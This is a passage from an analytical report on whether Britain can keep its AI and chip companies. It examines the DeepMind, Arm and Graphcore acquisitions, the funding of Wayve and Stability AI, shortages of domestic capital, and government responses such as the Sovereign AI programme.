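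Interviewers have only partly filled that gap, since many of his longer conversations take place in friendly settings. Google DeepMind produces one of the podcasts on which he discussed AGI. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a senior colleague at Google interviewed him. The Wall Street Journal's magazine published the October interview when it named him its technology innovator of the year. Interviewers in such settings are less likely to challenge his views, though the conversations are useful for learning what he believes.

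At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said the world would be in "uncharted territory" once AGI arrived, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. Since August he has had less power to act on such warnings because he no longer runs the laboratory. He still works for Alphabet, so the conflict of interest remains.

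## Can Britain keep the AI companies it produces?

Foreign buyers had acquired prominent British technology companies before DeepMind, and have acquired larger ones. Arm, Graphcore, Wayve and Stability AI have fared differently from one another, and their histories show that a company can keep its British offices while foreign owners control it or foreign investors provide much of its funding.

Searches found no articles by Titcomb on Arm or Wayve, so the evidence on these companies comes from other journalists and from the people who ran or financed them. The Telegraph did report on Arm's stock market listing in New York. Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce's *The Morning Market Report* cites the newspaper as saying that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had failed to persuade Arm to list in London as well. The digest doesn't name the reporter, so it is evidence only of the newspaper's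 interest in the subject, not Titcomb's.

### Four companies

Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, which use them in nearly all mobile phones. Reuters' *SoftBank Agrees to Buy Major Chip Firm for $32 Billion* (2016) reports that the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to buy Arm for £24.3 billion in July 2016. Arm was then the most valuable technology company on the London stock market. Its chief executive, Simon Segars, said Arm had not been looking for a buyer, but that SoftBank had made a great proposal and wanted to keep the company's managers and culture.

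Hermann Hauser, one of Arm's founders, called its loss of independence "a loss to the UK" in a letter published by his investment firm, Amadeus Capital (2016). In City AM's *Arm founder bemoans "sad day" for British tech market*, he predicted few initial problems but worried about the following five to ten years, when people in Japan would make the big strategic decisions.

SoftBank did make two such decisions within that time. It tried to sell Arm to the American chip company Nvidia for $40 billion, but the deal collapsed in 2022 after regulators and Arm's customers opposed it. SoftBank then listed Arm only in New York, which Arm called the "best path forward" for itself and its stakeholders. The listing in September 2023 raised $4.87 billion and valued Arm at about $55 billion, Fortune (2023) reported. By mid-2025 Arm was worth nearly $150 billion, and SoftBank still owned most of it, according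 to Sifted. Arm remains in Cambridge, but British shareholders who sold in 2016 missed a more than fourfold rise in Arm's value.

Graphcore, a Bristol company, designed AI chips and hoped to compete with Nvidia. SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for an undisclosed sum. The BBC's *Pioneering British AI chip designer bought by Japanese firm* gives a reported price of $500 million (£390 million), far below an earlier valuation of £2 billion. Investors had put in nearly $700 million, according to Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024), so if the reported price is right, they recovered at most about 71% of their money overall.

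Nigel Toon, Graphcore's co-founder and chief executive, said the sale would give the company the resources to compete globally. ThePrint reported that he told reporters the speed and scale of the AI boom had surprised the company, and called the investment needed "utterly massive". Graphcore kept its headquarters in Bristol and promised to hire more people in Britain. A year later, one of its co-founders had left, while Toon was still in charge.

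Wayve has stayed independent. Alex Kendall co-founded it in Cambridge in 2017, and it now develops self-driving software in London for carmakers. In May 2024 it raised $1 billion in a round led by SoftBank, with money from Nvidia and Microsoft. Prakash (2024) reported in *British Microsoft-backed self-driving startup Wayve raises $1 billion* that this was then a record for a European AI company.

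Reports disagree about how much Wayve raised in its next round, in February 2026. Coulter (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft and SoftBank back self-driving startup Wayve in $1.5bn round*, gives $1.5 billion, while City AM's *Wayve raises $1.2bn as self-driving firm gears up for robotaxi launch* gives $1.2 billion. Uber separately promised about $300 million, which it will pay as Wayve's driverless taxis reach agreed milestones. That probably explains the difference, although Coulter adds Uber's money on top of the larger figure. Politis' *Tech Giants Back Wayve With €1.02bn To Develop Robotic Taxi Fleet* values Wayve at about €7.29 billion (roughly $8.6 billion). Waymo, which Alphabet owns, is one of Wayve's competitors in London's driverless taxi trials.

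Stability AI's trouble began inside the company. Emad Mostaque co-founded it in London in 2019, and it became famous for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. It raised $101 million in 2022 but failed to raise a larger round as its costs grew. Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024, saying he wanted to work on decentralised AI. Bloomberg's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Emad Mostaque* (2024) also mentions staff departures, lawsuits and management problems. New investors put in about $80 million that June under a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju. By October, company filings showed that Mostaque, who had owned at least 75% of the shares, had given up control. Better access to capital might have kept the company going for longer without changing how it was managed, which it would not have fixed.

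### Why owners sell or list abroad

The usual explanation is that British start-ups can often raise their first few million pounds at home but struggle to raise the hundreds of millions they need later. Leandros Kalisperas, chief investment officer of the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, told IT Brief UK that British institutions too often stayed out of later funding rounds. Toon blamed pension funds in particular for having long been unwilling to invest in fast-growing start-ups.

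MoneyWeek's *How Britain abandoned its technology companies* (2026) traces this reluctance to the collapse of technology shares between 2000 and 2002, which it says permanently put professional British fund managers off the sector. Pension funds later sold shares to buy government bonds, sometimes with borrowed money, so that their assets would rise and fall with the pensions they owed. MoneyWeek calls this strategy a delusion, which is harsh on the trustees, whose job is to pay pensions, not to finance British technology. But thousands of separate, cautious decisions still left growing companies with fewer domestic investors.

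Computing costs make the shortage worse for AI companies. A firm that trains large models has to pay for chips and electricity long before it knows whether anyone will buy the result. A chip designer such as Graphcore must pay for several generations of hardware and software while competing with a company that already has most of the customers. These costs favour rich buyers. Many are American, but Japan's SoftBank bought both Arm and Graphcore, so American buyers are only part of the cause.

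Scarce capital doesn't explain the sale of Arm, which was profitable and already listed in London. Its shareholders sold because SoftBank offered about 40% more than the market price, and MoneyWeek says British fund managers were delighted to take it. More venture capital would not have prevented the sale, but shareholders who expected Arm to grow much faster might have refused the offer.

The London stock market has a related weakness. In a Reuters report on Arm's choice of New York, John and Mayo Cerqueiro (2023) described sluggish trading and low valuations that were driving companies to list elsewhere. Such departures can lead to more, because fund managers then have less reason to employ people who understand technology companies, and the next company can expect a lower price. But London lost Arm's listing partly because the company had already been sold to SoftBank, which made the decision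 seven years after British investors had given up their say in it.

### Is foreign ownership a loss?

Ian Hogarth's regret over the DeepMind sale rests on the idea that Britain gave up something worth much more than £400 million. ThePrint's commentary tries to estimate its value. Alphabet was worth about $400 billion when it bought DeepMind and has since gained roughly $4 trillion. If DeepMind accounts for just 1% of Alphabet's current value, it is worth about $44 billion, or £33 billion at the commentary's exchange rate, which is about 80 times the purchase price.

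The 1% is an illustration, and according to the commentary, nobody can easily say how much of Alphabet's growth came from DeepMind. The calculation also leaves out what Alphabet spent on DeepMind's losses and computers. An independent company would have had to sell shares to pay for both, leaving its original owners with a smaller part of any £33 billion. Many of those owners were American, so much of the gain would have left Britain anyway.

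DeepMind's payroll, however, suggests that Britain still benefits from the company despite its sale to Google. Its British company's accounts for 2019 show staff and related costs of roughly £470 million, so the £400 million Google paid for the whole business would have covered a little over ten months of them. Google paid that price once, to shareholders, but it pays salaries every year to people who mostly live in Britain, pay tax there and may later start companies there.

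This comparison is also flawed, because most of these researchers could have found other well-paid work, some of it in Britain. The benefit of foreign ownership is the difference between what they earned and did at DeepMind and what they would have earned and done otherwise, not the whole payroll. In return for the money, Alphabet owns what they produced. Still, the accounts show that the sale was not followed by the closure or neglect that people often fear from a takeover. Few British investors would have paid for such a large research staff with so little revenue expected.

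The 2023 citation study by Nightingale and Phillips raises the same difficulty. Excluding DeepMind cut Britain's share from 7.84% to 1.86%. They counted the American-owned laboratory as British because its research takes place in Britain, so by this measure the sale did not lower the country's scientific standing.

The second figure doesn't show what Britain would have had without DeepMind either, because it is calculated as if DeepMind's researchers would otherwise have written nothing. If half of the cited work would have happened in British universities or other British companies, Britain's share would have been about 4.85%. Nobody knows the true fraction, which depends on how many researchers DeepMind brought to Britain and how many it hired away from British employers. The study is more useful as a measure of Britain's exposure to Alphabet's decisions. If Alphabet moved all of DeepMind's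 research to California, Britain's share would fall towards 1.86%, and no British institution could prevent the move.

Former employees are another part of what Britain gets from DeepMind. David Silver, a professor at University College London who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in Britain. The company wants to build systems that learn from their own experience and so go beyond what people have written down. The Next Web reported that Silver later named six more co-founders, four of them from Google DeepMind. Three had worked with him on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. The company is evidence that DeepMind trained people who can attract backing, but it was ten months old and had no product, so it is not yet evidence that they can build a lasting British business.

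Others have taken their skills into foreign companies. According to Law Gazette, former DeepMind scientist Jonathan Schwarz co-founded Safe Sign Technologies, a British company that developed language models for legal work and was sold to the Canadian company Thomson Reuters. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, started his next AI company, Inflection, in California.

The stronger case against foreign ownership is about control, and the harm may take years to appear. Hauser gave SoftBank five to ten years. Google left executive authority over DeepMind in London for more than eleven years. Promises made at a sale offer little protection over such periods. SoftBank pledged to increase Arm's staff in Cambridge, but ThePrint's commentary warns that such pledges usually expire or leave the buyer room to evade them. Even a buyer that keeps its promise on jobs can sell the company again or decide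 where to list it.

On this evidence, Britain probably gained from Google's money for most of the decade after 2014. But it gave up the right to decide DeepMind's future, and how much it loses as a result depends on what Alphabet does with the laboratory from now on.

### What the government has done

Ministers now have powers that their predecessors lacked when Google bought DeepMind. Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act has required buyers to notify the government before they take a large stake in a company in AI or certain other sensitive fields, and ministers can block a purchase on security grounds. SoftBank still bought Graphcore. The company needed money, so a veto would have done little to keep it British unless somebody in Britain was willing to fund it.

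The government has therefore begun to invest. Its Sovereign AI programme, which has up to £500 million, buys stakes in British companies and is investing in Ineffable Intelligence alongside the British Business Bank. It also gives start-ups access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas. Computing time may be worth as much to a young laboratory as cash, since it reduces the expense that often sends founders to a large foreign company.

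The programme has also invested in OLIX, a chip company that James Dacombe founded in 2024. The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* calculates that 5% of a trillion-dollar AI chip market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, but that 5% share is only a hope. Graphcore also had a promising design and hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could not win enough customers to stay independent. If OLIX reaches the same stage, it will need far more money than a public fund of this size can provide.

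Sovereign AI and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos were among the investors who put $450 million into CuspAI, a Cambridge company that uses AI to search for new materials. The round valued CuspAI at $2.6 billion, according to AInauten's *Jeff Bezos and UK government invest in £2bn British startup CuspAI*. Public money can help attract private investors, but a government with a small stake cannot normally stop the other shareholders from accepting a good takeover offer. Sovereign AI's entire budget is less than half of what Wayve secured in February 2026.

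Larger sums would have to come from elsewhere. The British Business Bank has a financial capacity of £25.6 billion and has been making bigger direct investments, including one in Wayve. ThePrint's commentary recommends that the government go further and create incentives for institutions and ordinary savers to invest in British companies. This would address the shortage that Toon and Kalisperas describe. But savers could lose money, as Graphcore's investors did, and a pension fund among those investors would have lost its members' money.

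Alongside these investments, ministers have sought agreements with foreign-owned companies. Under the December 2025 partnership, Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its AI tools and planned an automated laboratory in Britain for discovering materials. The approach fits Hassabis's advice that Britain should use its strengths to influence how the world deploys AI. His advice does not require Britain to own the companies involved. That suits his position as an Alphabet executive, but it may also be realistic, given what a frontier model costs.

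Critics think Britain is becoming too reliant on foreign technology companies. In September 2026, a founder of GOV.UK, the government's website, warned that the country risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a handful of them as businesses and public services adopted AI (Koopman, 2026, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*). The following month, Nvidia's plan to invest $250 million in British AI safety research drew a similar objection (Koopman, 2026, *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*). Safety researchers who rely on a chip company's money may hesitate to publish findings that would hurt its sales.

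Days later the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, called for a national plan for AI sovereignty. According to Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, the council said Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" without urgent action. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reported the warning as a call for ministers to invest in domestic firms.

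Being a customer is not harmful in itself. Britain imports most of its computers, and a hospital that buys a better diagnostic system from abroad may serve its patients well. A buyer is at risk when it cannot switch suppliers, because the supplier can then raise prices or withdraw the service. Ministers could reduce that risk by insisting on contracts that let public bodies change suppliers, and by keeping enough publicly owned computing power to run models whose weights anyone can download. Both would cost much less than building a British competitor to Gemini.

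The agreement with Google DeepMind carries the same risk. Scientists who organise their work around the laboratory's tools will find it harder to stop using them, and Alphabet decides how long those tools remain available and on what terms. Eight months after the agreement, Alphabet put an executive in California in charge of the laboratory, and the British government had no formal say in the decision.
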